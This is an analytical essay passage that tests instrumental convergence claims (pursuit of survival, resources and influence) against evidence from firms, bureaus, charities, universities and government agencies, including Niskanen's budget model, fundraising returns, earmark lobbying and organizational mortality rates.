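The plywood mills faced the same prices for decades and still responded differently, which is evidence against a strong version of the idea that competition forces firms to behave alike whatever their owners want. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2025) provides a closer test by comparing Italian firms that their workers bought, usually when the firm was in financial trouble, with similar firms that also restructured but kept conventional owners. Employment fell by about 35 per cent after the workers took over, mostly because people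 left voluntarily, but the difference disappeared within three years. Benveniste found no significant effect on investment or value added per worker.

The two groups of firms ended up about the same size under owners with different goals. This fits a version of instrumental convergence in which both kinds of owner need roughly the same workforce and equipment to earn a living from the same business. It fits market pressure equally well, and neither explanation requires that the owners wanted to grow. The workers did use their control to make weekly wages more equal, and their firms were about a third more likely to have no managers.

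Conversion can also distort the comparison. From 1989 onwards, ten British building societies (mutuals that lent money for homes) became banks or were absorbed by them, and none is still an independent company. The American insurers MetLife and Prudential gave up mutual ownership in 2000 and 2001. Conversion let managers raise money for expansion by selling shares, while members received shares or cash. A researcher who compares investor-owned firms with mutuals today will count these organizations as investor-owned, so the remaining mutuals may look less interested in growth than mutuals were in general.

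These conversions also count against Bostrom's proposal that agents will have an instrumental goal of keeping their final goals unchanged. Members of the building societies voted to replace an organization that served borrowers and savers with one that served shareholders, and some people had opened accounts only to collect the conversion payment.

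## Budget growth and influence-seeking in public agencies and nonprofits

Government agencies and charities have no shareholders or cooperative members to enrich, so they are a better test of how broadly instrumental convergence applies than dairies or insurers are. But as in large companies, growth may benefit the people in charge and do little for the mission.

### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

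The economist William Niskanen argued that the heads of government bureaus try to get the largest budget they can. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed what an official might want, including salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage, and ease of running or changing the bureau. He claimed that all of these increase with the bureau's total budget, and that even officials who mainly want to serve the public will seek a larger one. His argument is very close to Goal Pursuit, applied to officials instead of organizations. In his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, he dropped the claim for ease of running or changing the bureau, both of which may well get harder as the bureau grows.

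The model has four steps:

1. The legislature pays a lump sum for a whole programme, without paying a price per unit.
2. The legislature knows what a programme of any size is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what the programme would cost.
3. The bureau offers a large programme on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. As Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains, it also exaggerates the cost of smaller programmes so that none of them looks like a better deal.
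4. The bureau enlarges the programme until its total benefit only just covers its total cost.

Suppose a bureau repairs roads. The first mile is worth about \$100,000 to the legislature, each further mile is worth \$1,000 less, and every mile costs \$60,000. (These figures are invented.) In thousands of dollars, $Q$ miles are worth $100Q - Q^2/2$ and cost $60Q$. The efficient programme stops at 40 miles, where the last mile is worth exactly what it costs. The bureau continues until

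$$100Q - \frac{Q^2}{2} = 60Q, \quad\text{so that}\quad Q = 80.$$

| | Efficient programme | Bureau's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Miles repaired | 40 | 80 |
| Budget | \$2.4 million | \$4.8 million |
| Value to the legislature | \$3.2 million | \$4.8 million |
| Value less cost | \$800,000 | nothing |
| Value of the last mile | \$60,000 | \$20,000 |

The bureau's budget is twice the efficient one. To get it, the bureau has to claim that 40 miles would cost at least \$3.2 million. An auditor who visited the sites would find no waste, because each mile does cost \$60,000. The budget is inefficient because the second 40 miles cost more than they are worth.

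Ordinary waste appears when costs are low. If a mile cost \$40,000, the efficient programme would be 60 miles. But repairs beyond 100 miles are worth nothing to the legislature, so the bureau would stop there and collect \$5 million for work it could do for \$4 million. Niskanen thought that a bureau in this position has no reason to find out its lowest possible cost. In his own example, where inputs become more expensive as the bureau buys more, the bureau produces 167 units at a cost of 19,444, while a competitive industry would produce 100 units at 10,000. Niskanen concluded in the book that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

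### Whether officials want larger budgets

Much of this result comes from how the bureau and the legislature bargain. Suppose the road bureau had to quote a price per mile and let the legislature choose how many miles to buy. At a price of $p$ thousand dollars, the legislature would buy $100 - p$ miles, for a budget of $p(100 - p)$. The budget is largest when $p$ is 50 and falls at higher prices. Since a mile costs 60, the bureau would do best to quote 60 and sell 40 miles. Its budget would then be efficient, even though its head still wanted the largest one possible. Reasonable budgets therefore don't show that officials lack ambition. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), Niskanen began with a passive legislature and later in his book let its members pursue their own interests.

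Niskanen also revised his account of what officials want. adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians*, a set of notes on his later work, describes their new objective as the discretionary budget, which is the difference between what the legislature pays and what the output costs. In the road example, the discretionary budget is zero at 80 miles. If the bureau could charge the full value of whatever it produced, its discretionary budget would be largest at 40 miles, where it would reach \$800,000. The revised model predicts a programme of the right size at too high a price, so officials would still be seeking resources, but not growth.

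The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy made a more basic objection in 1991, arguing that senior officials gain little from a larger total budget because much of it passes straight through to contractors, local governments or people on benefits. Growth in routine work mostly helps junior staff, who get more posts and promotions, while their superiors get more to manage. Dunleavy expected senior officials to shape their bureau into a small, prestigious unit that advises ministers, and to move routine work elsewhere. From 1988 the British government moved most civil servants from central departments into separate agencies. This fits his theory, but Margaret Thatcher's government also wanted the reform, so it is hard to tell how much officials' preferences mattered.

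American agencies have also sometimes refused to grow. As director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, J. Edgar Hoover resisted taking on drug enforcement, apparently because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents. He protected the bureau's reputation and independence, which are also forms of power. His case is much stronger evidence against budget growth as a convergent goal for agencies than against influence as one.

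In 1991 the Canadian political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion published a collection of tests of the budget-maximizing model. Officials did generally ask for more money than they already had, but this doesn't show that they asked for as much as possible. The evidence that growth improved their pay and careers was weak, which undermines Niskanen's explanation of why they ask for more.

Dolan (2002), in *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the views of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top managers of the US federal government. The executives generally wanted less government spending than the public did. Government Executive (2002) reports that this held even for their own programmes. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending on health care, child care and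 AIDS research than the public did, and thought that public schools deserved an increase more than these programmes did.

Dolan's findings are good evidence against the idea that officials always favour more money for their own field. They are weaker evidence about what officials do, because a manager who privately thinks her programme has enough money may still request more when her staff expect it. Comparing officials with the public also makes officials look more restrained, because people often tell pollsters that they want more spending on most services when the question doesn't mention taxes.

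### How fundraising can reveal what a charity wants

Nobody votes a charity a lump sum, but its tax return shows how much it spent on fundraising. Steinberg (1986), in *The Revealed Objective Functions of Nonprofit Firms*, used this to infer whether charities try to maximize their total revenue or the amount left over for services. Brooks (2005), in *What Do Nonprofit Organizations Seek?*, sets out the reasoning with a simple formula. Suppose a charity's leaders value a mixture of service spending $S$ and total revenue $R$,

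$$u = \alpha S + (1 - \alpha)R,$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 if they care only about services and 0 if they care only about revenue. Whatever the charity doesn't spend on fundraising $F$ goes to services, so $S = R - F$ and the formula reduces to $u = R - \alpha F$. The leaders do best when the last dollar of fundraising brings in exactly $\alpha$ dollars. A charity that maximizes services therefore stops when another dollar of fundraising would bring in only a dollar, while one that maximizes revenue continues until another dollar would bring in nothing.

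Suppose a charity that spends $F$ thousand dollars on fundraising raises $3F - F^2/200$ thousand. If it maximizes services, it spends \$200,000 and raises \$400,000, which leaves \$200,000 for its work. If it maximizes revenue, it spends \$300,000 and raises \$450,000, which leaves \$150,000. The revenue-maximizing charity is larger but helps fewer people, so its extra fundraising isn't a means to its mission.

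Steinberg estimated the return on the last fundraising dollar for nonprofits in four American metropolitan areas in the mid-1970s. Brooks repeated the estimate using the 2001 tax returns of 189,881 nonprofits across the country.

| Sector | Steinberg's conclusion | Brooks's estimate of what one more fundraising dollar brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | Maximizes services | \$1.85 |
| Education | Maximizes services | \$1.32 |
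| Health | Maximizes revenue | \$2.61 |
| Social welfare | Maximizes services | \$0.03 |

(Steinberg couldn't determine the objective of research organizations.)

The two studies disagree about health and social welfare. Brooks's figure for social welfare charities is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make them revenue maximizers. He notes that they may instead be bad at fundraising, or may be trying to attract donors who will give in later years.

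Brooks's figures above \$1 fit neither objective. If another dollar of fundraising brings in \$2.61, a hospital charity that spent more on fundraising could have more revenue and more money for patients. Brooks thinks that most charities want to maximize services but fundraise too little to do so, perhaps because donors regard the expense as wasteful. The rating organization Charity Navigator, for instance, gives its lowest fundraising score to a food bank that raises less than \$5 per dollar spent. But Brooks compares different charities in a single year, and a famous charity may both spend more on fundraising and attract more gifts for other reasons, which would make his estimates too high. In a student paper, *Estimating The Returns to Charitable Fundraising*, Khan (2021) partly avoids this problem by using changes in Britain's minimum wage, and still finds that an extra £1 of fundraising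 brings in £1.45 at a typical large environmental charity.

If charities do stop fundraising this early, they are far from accumulating resources without limit. They can still harm one another, because some of the money they raise would have gone to other charities. In *Do Nonprofits Engage in Excessive Fundraising?*, Gayle (2024) estimates that 27 to 31 per cent of fundraising spending from 2008 to 2018 was excessive from society's point of view, mainly for this reason. The study assumes that charities maximize what they raise after costs, so it doesn't test whether they do. In *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses*, Gayle and Harrison (2026) find that when one charity increases its fundraising, its rivals mostly reduce theirs. Competition for donors therefore doesn't seem to produce an arms race.

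Fisman and Hubbard's *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* finds that many American nonprofits have endowments too large to justify as protection against bad years, and compares this to Jensen's argument about companies with spare cash. But a large endowment isn't proof that managers have put their own interests first, because it can also fund work that will take decades.

Nonprofits may also pursue revenue because it is easy to count. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that total revenue is a simple way to motivate staff and judge success, whereas a charity's impact depends on what would have happened without it. A director who reports revenue to her board every month may come to pursue it only because it is the figure she reports. In the accounts, this would look like instrumental convergence, even though nobody had judged that the extra revenue served the mission.

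### Universities that lobby for earmarks

An earmark is a line in a spending bill that gives money to a named project. American universities usually compete for federal research money through peer review, but an earmark lets them avoid this. Academic earmarking began in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists, Kenneth Schlossberg and Gerald Cassidy, to get money for a nutrition centre. They then offered the same service to other universities. Academic earmarks grew from less than \$17 million in 1980 to nearly \$1.7 billion in 2001. Universities' lobbying spending rose from \$23 million in 1998 to \$62 million in 2003, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

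*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) uses earmarks to estimate what universities gain from lobbying. Universities suit this kind of study better than firms, because the law states the exact amount of each earmark and most universities lobby for little else. Universities also can't set up political action committees, so campaign contributions are less likely to distort the estimates.

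They found that the return depends on who represents the university in Congress. If its representative sits on the House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, 10 per cent more lobbying brings 2.8 per cent more in earmarks. The figure is 3.5 per cent if one of its senators sits on the equivalent Senate committee. Universities with neither connection gain little or nothing. In an average year in the late 1990s, a university that lobbied spent about \$126,000 on it and received earmarks worth \$1.92 million, or 15 times as much. At that ratio, the last dollar of lobbying would bring in

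$$0.28 \times 15 \approx \$4.20 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.35 \times 15 \approx \$5.25$$

for a university with a connection. De Figueiredo and Silverman's 2002 draft had given much higher average returns, of \$11 to \$17 per dollar for the Senate committee and \$20 to \$36 for the House committee.

*Rent seeking in academia* (Public Economics, 2005) uses differences in universities' overhead rates to separate the effect of lobbying from other advantages. These rates determine how much the government adds to a research grant for buildings and administration. They might affect how much a university can spend on lobbying, but a university with expensive laboratories may both have a high rate and be more attractive to Congress as a place to fund a project.

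Goal Realization holds for some universities but not for others with similar missions, depending on a committee seat the university doesn't control. Firms' returns on lobbying seem to vary similarly with how much they have at stake.

The study also gives a rare estimate of how many nonprofits lobby, because it started from a list of 2,382 institutions and not from the lobbying register. From 1997 to 1999, the institutions lobbied in only 423 of 7,146 institution-years, or about 6 per cent, which is lower than the tenth of listed companies that lobby. Many that didn't lobby were small colleges, and some may have spent too little on lobbying to have to report it. But the 2002 draft found that the large majority of universities with a representative on one of the committees didn't lobby, although they would have gained most. These low rates are some of the clearest evidence against a broad version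 of Goal Pursuit, since the lobbying was legal and apparently very profitable.

Top research universities were less likely than lower-ranked ones to receive earmarks, and the draft suggests that they prefer to rely on peer-reviewed grants, which they are good at winning. The top 50 to 100 research universities and their associations still lobby Congress to give more money to the agencies that award competitive grants.

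*Congressional pork fatter than ever* (Grant) reports that 920 universities and colleges received earmarks by the 2008 financial year, worth more than \$2 billion in total. The number may have grown because more institutions noticed the returns, or because more lobbyists approached them, as Schlossberg and Cassidy did.

### Cities in the housing crisis

Cities and counties also want earmarks for roads, sewers and police equipment. Comparing cities that lobby with those that do not can't show whether lobbying helps to win earmarks, because a city may hire a lobbyist when it already expects an earmark. Gordon (2019), in *The Returns to Lobbying*, therefore used changes in local house prices as an instrument for lobbying. American local governments depend heavily on property taxes, so a fall in house prices threatens their income. During the housing crisis, prices fell by different amounts in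 different places, for reasons that Gordon argues had little to do with how Congress distributed earmarks.

House prices strongly predicted lobbying, and Gordon concludes that local governments lobbied to make up for property taxes they expected to lose. He found no evidence that lobbying increased their earmarks overall. Among governments that received an earmark, those that lobbied got larger ones. But this comparison leaves out every government that lobbied and got nothing, and the lobbying governments that did receive earmarks may have had unusually good projects or powerful representatives.

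The timing of the lobbying supports Goal Pursuit, because local governments sought influence when their ability to provide services was under threat. The earmark result casts doubt on Goal Realization, at least for this use of lobbyists. But a city's lobbyist may achieve things that wouldn't appear in a count of earmarks, such as a change to a grant formula. Congress may also have sent more money to places where the housing crisis was worst, which would make house prices a poor instrumental variable.

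### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

Survival and goal-content integrity, two of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, usually go together, since a charity that closes can't pursue its mission. But once a charity has completed its mission, it may have to adopt a new one to survive.

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It paid for polio research and patient care with small donations from ordinary people, raised through a campaign called the March of Dimes. The foundation funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and the large trial of 1954. In April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine worked, and polio cases in the United States soon fell steeply.

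The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis had about 3,000 local chapters and was widely known, but polio was disappearing. In 1958 it announced that it would work on birth defects and arthritis. It soon concentrated on birth defects, later renamed itself the March of Dimes after its fundraising campaign, and now works mainly on the health of mothers and babies.

The March of Dimes stayed open by replacing its original goal of defeating polio. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will try both to survive and to preserve their final goals (goal-content integrity), but survival is useful to an agent only as a means to its final goal. If defeating polio had been the foundation's sole final goal, it would have had reason to stay open while patients needed care and children needed vaccinating. After that, it would have had no reason to continue, and certainly none to adopt a new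 goal in order to stay open.

One explanation is that the foundation's leaders and volunteers had always wanted to protect children from disease, and polio was only their first project. In that case, their final goal did not change in 1958. The sociologist David Sills, who studied the foundation's volunteers, reported in 1957 that many already saw it as an organization that could take on other diseases. A national fundraising network is also expensive to build, so reusing the existing one may have been the cheapest way to help children. On this account, the case supports Goal Pursuit and has little to do with goal-content integrity.

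Another explanation is that the foundation's survival benefited its staff, who had careers there, and its volunteers, who had friends and standing in their towns through it. They would have had reason to seek a new cause even if another charity could have done the work better. The order of events fits this explanation slightly better, since the foundation's leaders had an organization before they chose its next purpose. But anyone who wanted to help children and already had 3,000 chapters would also have had to look for a new disease to work on.

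The National Tuberculosis Association, founded in 1904, also turned to other lung diseases as tuberculosis declined and is now the American Lung Association. But some organizations close when they succeed. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, shut down within a year of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to legalize it nationwide. Its leaders had defined its purpose as a single legal change, which left less room to treat another cause as part of the same mission. A sample of today's charities would leave out groups that closed this way, and so would overstate how often organizations put survival ahead of their original goal.

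## How long firms and agencies survive

The March of Dimes has been open since 1938, a long time for any organization. Instrumental convergence predicts that organizations will try to survive for as long as that serves their goals. Statistics show fairly well how long companies and government agencies last, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those that ended had been trying to survive.

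### The half-life of a listed company

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales to the Compustat database and as dead when it stopped, so a death means only that the company no longer published its own accounts.

About half of the companies disappeared within ten years of entering the database, and a company's age made little difference to its risk. One that had been listed for thirty years was roughly as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been listed for ten. When the death rate is constant, the share of companies left after $t$ years is

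$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h},$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time it takes for half of them to disappear. With a half-life of ten years, 50 per cent are left after ten years, 25 per cent after twenty and $(1/2)^5$, or about 3 per cent, after fifty. This is the same as losing 6.7 per cent of the remaining companies every year.

The estimated half-life of companies ranges from 7 to 12 years, depending on how one treats those still operating in 2009. Leaving them out gives 7 years, which is too short because it removes many of the longest-lived companies. Dividing the number of deaths by the total years of observation across all companies gives a death rate of 5.8 per cent a year and a half-life of 12 years. Two methods that don't assume a constant death rate give 10.5 and 10.8 years.

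Daepp and colleagues also calculate that, of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. But they use a death rate of 10 per cent a year, which implies a half-life of 7 years. With a half-life of 10 years, about 98,000 would last one century and 95 would last two, which fits better with the handful of very old companies that exist. The oldest known company, the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

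British data give a similar half-life. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 companies survived for 70 years after 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years if the death rate was constant. *On the Mortality of Companies* argues instead that company death rates, like human ones, fall in early life and rise in old age. Its evidence for the rise is a sample of 53 large British companies that had all ceased trading. In such a sample, the measured death rate must reach 100 per cent when the last company closes, so the rise could come from the choice of sample.

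### New businesses

The death rate does fall with age among new businesses. The table combines first-year and five-year figures from Van Dyke's *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (2025), the ten-year figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024), and longer-run averages from Sherwood News (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

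| Years since opening | Still open | Share of remaining businesses that closed each year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7% |
| 20 | about 20% | about 5% |
| 30 | about 13% | about 4% |

More recent businesses have survived at about the same rate, despite the pandemic. Axios (2025) reports that 51.6 per cent of those that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. The rate ranged from 41.1 per cent in Washington state to 57.6 per cent in West Virginia.

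These figures overstate how many companies end because they count establishments, which are usually single locations (Grimoldby, 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*). If a supermarket chain closes one branch, that counts as a death even though the company continues. Grimoldby also reports that establishments dating from before March 1993 make up 14 per cent of the American total but employ 38 per cent of private-sector workers.

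Closing isn't always a failure. Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, found in 2003 that owners described about a third of closed businesses as successful at closure. An owner may retire or find a better-paid job. Survival also depends on ownership. In Uruguay, worker-run firms were less likely to close than conventional firms of the same age.

### Why a merger is a poor sign of a failure to survive

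Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of the firm deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Most of the rest were classed as "other" or had no listed cause, so the true share of failures could be much higher than the combined 8 per cent for bankruptcy and liquidation.

Shareholders often gain when their company ends in a merger. If its shares trade at \$50 and a rival offers \$65, they can take the money and invest it elsewhere, so they don't need that company to survive. Moeller and colleagues' figures imply that shareholders of companies acquired between 1998 and 2001 gained about \$106 billion.

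An organization that valued survival for its own sake would refuse acquisition offers. Bostrom treats survival only as a means, so a company that accepts a good offer is consistent with his reasoning. It also shows a limit to that reasoning, because survival is much less useful to an organization whose owners can pursue their goal after it is gone. A charity running the only hospital in a town would find it harder to close and leave its work to others.

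In 2008 the board of Yahoo, the American internet company, rejected a takeover offer of about \$45 billion from Microsoft, saying that it undervalued the company. In 2017 Yahoo sold its main internet business to Verizon for about \$4.5 billion. The remaining company, Altaba, mostly held shares in the Chinese retailer Alibaba, and its shareholders voted in 2019 to liquidate it. The board's refusal in 2008 may have been a judgment about price rather than self-preservation, since the Alibaba shares later became worth far more than the business that Verizon bought.

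### Whether government agencies are immortal

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman argued in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that American agencies rarely close. Of the 175 agencies he found in the executive departments of 1923, 148 were still operating in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they are. Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close. (Lewis describes the sample as 421 agencies, but that includes 246 newer ones that were in it only because they were still open in 1973.)

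Lewis instead listed 426 federal agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so one can estimate a death rate the same way as for companies.

| Sample | Ended each year | Half-life at that rate |
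|---|---|---|
| North American listed companies, 1950–2009 | 5.8% | 12 years |
| US agencies that opened in 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 3.8% | 18 years |
| US agencies open in 1923 (Kaufman) | 0.3% | about 200 years |

(The agency figures assume a constant death rate.)

Counting rules explain part of the difference. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He didn't count an agency that only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Olney had advised the railways not to destroy, counts as ended because Congress abolished it in 1995, although a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work. More agencies would count as ended under a looser rule. *Organizational Demography* describes an approach that treats a new name as the end of an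 agency's previous form, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic control body in 1998.

Agencies almost always survive if survival means that the government keeps doing their work, but they last only somewhat longer than listed companies if it means that the same organization keeps doing it. Self-preservation is about the organization, so Lewis's rule is the better one for testing it.

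### What puts an agency at risk

Politics seems to affect an agency's survival more than anything the agency does for itself. Lewis found that an agency's risk of ending was 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, and more than twice as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. Agencies created by Congress through law were about half as likely to end as those created by the president.

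Greasley and Hanretty (2016) summarize the American research as attributing agency closures to an "unfriendly majority", but in Lewis's main estimates a change of House majority had no clear effect unless the presidency also changed hands.

Lewis found that agencies with larger starting budgets were not significantly more likely to survive. If officials seek growth partly to make their agency safer, this is evidence that growth doesn't help, though Lewis did not test the effect of later growth.

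Downs, an early theorist of bureaucracy, claimed in 1967 that older bureaus are less likely to die. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk of closure should not fall steadily with age. Its model also predicts that closures are least likely when the deficit is high, because closing an agency costs money.

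In the United Kingdom, politics also mattered more than performance in deciding which agencies closed. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Missing performance targets didn't raise an agency's risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies with financial autonomy were somewhat safer, which is some evidence that independence helps an agency survive. British agencies also resisted closure, and Dommett and Skelcher (2014) found that their choice of defence strategy made a difference.

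### The American closures of 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most American foreign aid since 1961, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. The case fits Lewis's findings well, because a Democratic president had founded the agency and a Republican one closed it while his party controlled both chambers of Congress. USAID closed despite managing tens of billions of dollars a year and being recognized by Congress in a 1998 law. The closure came when the federal deficit was very large, contrary to Carpenter and Lewis's prediction, although a single case can't refute a claim about probabilities.

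A count of closures can miss deep cuts to an agency that stays open. In March 2025, President Trump ordered his education secretary to begin closing the Department of Education, but only Congress can abolish a department. Although the department lost about half its staff that year, it would still count as a survivor under Lewis's rule.

### Whether influence buys survival

If influence helps organizations survive, those with political connections should last longer. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) examined 450 listed companies in 35 countries that had a politician, or a politician's relative or friend, as a top officer or large shareholder. It matched each with an unconnected company of similar size in the same industry, usually from the same country. Between 1997 and 2002, governments bailed out 51 of the connected companies (11.3 per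 cent) and 20 of the unconnected ones (4.4 per cent).

Malaysia accounts for 17 of the 51, but without it the rates are still 9.2 and 4.6 per cent. A more serious concern is that earlier studies had identified 25 of the 51 as connected, and those researchers may have noticed some of them because they were already notorious. The gap is smaller for companies with a politician among their top officers, at 6.5 against 2.3 per cent, but it is still statistically significant.

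Bailouts can prevent only a small share of company disappearances. The connected companies received about 7 more bailouts per 100 companies over six years, or a little more than one a year. About 6 or 7 in 100 listed companies disappear each year, so even if every extra bailout saved a company, connections would prevent about one disappearance in six. This comparison is rough because the samples differ and because bailouts don't prevent mergers, the most common way companies disappear.

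It is also unclear whether the companies had sought their connections. Faccio and colleagues count Fiat as connected because its largest shareholder, Giovanni Agnelli, was an Italian senator. His seat may have been useful to Fiat, but the data don't show that Fiat wanted him to have it. The results therefore support Goal Realization more than Goal Pursuit. Bailed-out companies with connections also performed worse than other bailed-out companies, both at the time of the bailout and over the next two years, so some of the money probably kept weak companies going.

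In *Politics and Finance*, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) list other benefits of political ties, including government contracts, cheaper debt and weaker enforcement. Any of these could help a company survive without a bailout.

*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) measured survival using records of all Italian firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014. Firms with political connections were more likely to survive and grew faster in sales and employees, but not in productivity. A regression discontinuity, which compares firms just on either side of a cut-off, gave the same result. This makes it less likely that connected firms did better only because they were better to begin with.

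Akcigit and colleagues also found that market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. Connections may not have caused the lack of innovation, since a firm that is already dominant may have less reason to develop new products. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, which includes better technology alongside survival and resources. If a firm can protect its position more cheaply through politicians than through research, pursuing one instrumental goal can weaken the pursuit of another. Industries with more connected firms also had less healthy patterns of entry and growth, so those firms may have survived partly at the expense of newer ones.

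### Unwilling to survive or unable to

High death rates could mean that organizations don't pursue survival very strongly, or that they pursue it but are bad at it. Only the first would count against Goal Pursuit. Death rates alone don't show which is true, because a company that fought a takeover and lost looks the same in Compustat as one whose directors had been looking for a buyer.

Better evidence would come from organizations that had a choice. Let $V$ be what a company is worth to its shareholders if it continues, and $B$ what they would get if it ended. A board that serves only the shareholders should end the company whenever $B > V$, while one that also values survival by an amount $s$ will wait until

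$$B > V + s.$$

It is hard to infer $s$ from takeover bids, because a board may also refuse a bid to get a higher one. $s$ is probably small if most boards that refuse later sell at a better price, and probably large if they refuse every price or change the rules so that shareholders can't accept.

Companies that hold more cash than their shares are worth would provide a cleaner test. Suppose a drug company's only product fails, leaving it with \$100 million in cash and a stock market value of \$70 million. If it closed and paid out the cash, its shareholders would get \$30 million more than their shares are worth, less the cost of closing. If it starts developing another drug instead, its directors either know something that investors don't or are putting the company's survival ahead of its owners' interests. Researchers could count how many such companies liquidate voluntarily and how many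 carry on until the money runs out.

Some organizations outside business choose to close because their leaders judge that survival would not serve the mission. Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation would spend nearly all of his fortune and close in 2045, because he thought the money would do more good if spent sooner. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to American public radio and television, lost its funding from Congress in 2025. Its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it rather than keep an unfunded body that politicians could interfere with.

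Agencies are harder to test, because they don't decide whether they continue, and federal law restricts them from using public money to lobby Congress. An agency that appears to accept its closure may have had no legal way to fight it. The behaviour of its leaders can still be informative. The economist Alfred Kahn, chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1977, campaigned for the law that ended its control of air fares and routes and set a date for closing it. He wanted cheaper and more competitive air travel, which the board's regulation hindered. His campaign is strong evidence of his own goals, but weaker evidence of what the board's permanent staff would have chosen, because he was appointed by a president who favoured deregulation.

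## Why organizations behave alike: choice, selection, imitation or managers' interests

Alfred Kahn's campaign to close his own board is revealing because his goal conflicted with the board's survival. More often the mission, the leaders' careers and the organization's survival all favour the same action, which makes it hard to tell why an organization lobbied, grew or stayed open. There are four main explanations:

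- Choice. Leaders see that influence or size would help the mission and pursue it for that reason.
- Selection. Organizations that happen to have influence or size last longer or grow faster than the rest, whether or not anyone planned it.
- Imitation. Organizations copy one another, obey the same rules and hire people with the same training.
- Managers' interests. The people who run organizations want similar things for themselves, such as pay, status and safe jobs.

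Of these explanations, Goal Pursuit describes only choice, but several can apply to the same organization. A charity's directors might hire a lobbyist to fight a funding cut, then keep her after the vote because the chief executive enjoys visiting Congress.

### Survivors that look purposeful

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) showed how an industry could look as if its firms had chosen well even if none of them had. Alchian argued that a firm can't simply choose the most profitable action, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. But only profitable firms survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

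Alchian pictured thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. An observer might praise them for planning well, although they were only lucky. If somebody moved the petrol stations to another road, the observer would soon see traffic there instead, even though no traveller had changed course.

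The same reasoning limits what researchers can learn by asking managers. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully says that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will still end up using less labour.

A long life doesn't prove foresight either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. The chance that a pair is still playing after $N$ tosses is about

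$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}.$$

After ten years $N$ is about 105 million, and roughly 80 of the million pairs are still playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about 8 pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. (Alchian's figures are slightly higher.) So if enough companies started, we should expect a few very old ones from luck alone.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms run on routines, settled ways of doing things such as pricing or research. A firm keeps its routines while its profits are satisfactory and otherwise looks for new ones, partly by copying other firms. Profitable firms also expand, so their routines can spread even if no other firm fails. Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms and got growth broadly like that of the United States in the first half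 of the twentieth century, although no simulated firm maximized its profit.

A lobbying office could be one of these routines. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new firms happen to lobby and that no firm ever changes its mind. Each year 5 per cent of the firms that lobby close, compared with 8 per cent of the others. (These rates are invented.) After 30 years the numbers left are

$$100 \times 0.95^{30} \approx 21 \quad\text{and}\quad 900 \times 0.92^{30} \approx 74,$$

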